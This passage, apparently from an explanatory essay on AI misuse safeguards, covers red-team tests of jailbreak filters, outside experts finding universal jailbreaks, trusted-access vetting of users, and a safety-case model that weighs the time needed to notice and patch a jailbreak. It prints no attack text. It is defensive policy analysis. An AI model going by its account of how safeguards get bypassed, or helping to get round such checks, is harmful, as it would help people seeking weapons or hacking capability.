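A weakness counted as serious if it drew out at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave on more than five of the eight questions. The new design appears to have halved the rate. But with only two weaknesses, the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance.

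There are better reasons for caution. Cunningham and colleagues all work for Anthropic. They also mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the last row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The 1,700 hours are also few compared with what a public product faces. Ten thousand curious users would reach that total if each spent about ten minutes, though most would be much less skilled.

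Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse, so a successful attacker may get poor advice. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks on the 2025 system to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between those two scores is worrying, though, because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that lowers the score even less.

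Prevention now works well enough against weapons questions that a vendor would be unwise to rely on response alone. Very few customers need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can block the whole subject and affect almost none of them. Prevention is unlikely to work as well against phishing or hacking, because many customers need login pages and scripts that scan a network.

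### Letting some people in

If a filter can't tell honest requests from harmful ones, the vendor can instead use trusted access, which means opening a risky capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5 and plans to do the same with Fable 5's riskier hacking help.

Vetting users also makes sense for biology, where Anthropic's retrained classifier wrongly flagged many advanced questions. A vendor that had checked a vaccine researcher's employer and project could let her questions through without loosening the filter for everyone.

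The check also makes mistakes. Suppose 20,000 honest security researchers and 50 criminals apply, and the vendor wrongly rejects 10% of the first group and wrongly accepts 10% of the second. Five criminals get in instead of 50, but the vendor also shuts out 2,000 people whose job is to find flaws before criminals do.

Those 2,000 are unlikely to be a random selection. A large bank has a compliance department and a contract with the vendor, but a freelancer, a student or an unpaid open-source maintainer may have nothing to show except their work, and many won't apply at all. Moussouris made this complaint about Mythos.

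Country can also be a barrier to access, as it was under the June export order and for the life scientists who used resold access to Claude. Some of those scientists may have been doing excellent work, but a check that begins with nationality would not reveal that.

Trusted access also can't replace monitoring, because the key to an account with fewer restrictions would be worth more to a thief. The vendor has to keep monitoring trusted users, and a customer's objection to stored records matters most in these cases.

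When a single answer is enough to cause harm, trusted access is one of the few measures that reduce the risk much, because it limits how many people can ask. Some people can still ask, so a vendor should consider whether anyone needs the capability enough to justify offering it.

### Adding response time to the estimate of risk

A vendor that combines prevention and response can use a safety case to judge whether they are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

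The developer first measures prevention in hours. It pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. Banning the testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates how the extra time affects the risk. Suppose a novice needs 150 answers and asks for five a day. With an unguarded model, he would finish in 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, he would need 120. Most people give up on projects that take four months, so the safeguards lower the risk even though he could still finish.

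The estimated risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that somebody who works for time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient people.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and each one who finishes has a 1% chance of succeeding. All 20 would work for 30 days, but only four would work for 120. If finishing takes 30 days without safeguards and 120 with them, safeguards cut the number who finish from 20 to four. Expected successes fall from 0.2 a year, or one every five years, to 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. To find the risk the product adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had the assistant. The numbers in this example are invented, and Clymer and colleagues admit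 that real ones would be very uncertain.

The same estimate can also account for trusted access, which reduces the number of attempts, and for measures outside the product. For example, faster repair of public infrastructure would reduce the damage from each successful attack.

Response time matters because the 90 extra days may not last. After release, far more people are looking for jailbreaks than the developer could hire, and one of them may publish a method that removes the delay for everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulated this worst case. The risk didn't jump at once, because people still needed time to carry out their projects. With their example settings, the yearly rate of harm crossed the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appeared.

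The imaginary developer promises to correct any such problem within one month, so it has time to spare. It keeps paying testers after release, lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets, and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If it can't repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the assistant. A developer that isn't prepared to do this can't honestly make the promise, though the Fable 5 suspension showed how much restricting access can hurt customers.

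In this calculation, prevention makes each harmful project take longer, and response limits how long any jailbreak keeps working. The developer must check that the total time to notice and fix a jailbreak is shorter than the time the risk takes to exceed the acceptable level. Anthropic's 2023 promise to patch within half the time in which harm could occur follows similar reasoning.

The month and the three months are both illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for whatever a real developer could reliably manage, and suggest running drills before release. The three months depends on the invented settings, and it is an average across many simulated attempts, so someone could succeed sooner. In the example above, a person who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would finish in 30 days, just as a developer that took the full month completed the repair.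 Anyone who had got halfway would also keep the answers they already had.

A jailbreak that its finder keeps private is harder to account for. If monitoring also misses it, the month never starts. The developer can still argue that its testers are better than any novice and would probably have found the method first. That is plausible if the finder is a lone amateur, but much less so if it is a state's intelligence service.

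The argument also fails when a few answers lead to harm within hours, because no realistic repair is quick enough. Clymer and colleagues leave this case open. For now, a developer facing it should withhold the capability unless it can show that its preventive measures are enough without any response.
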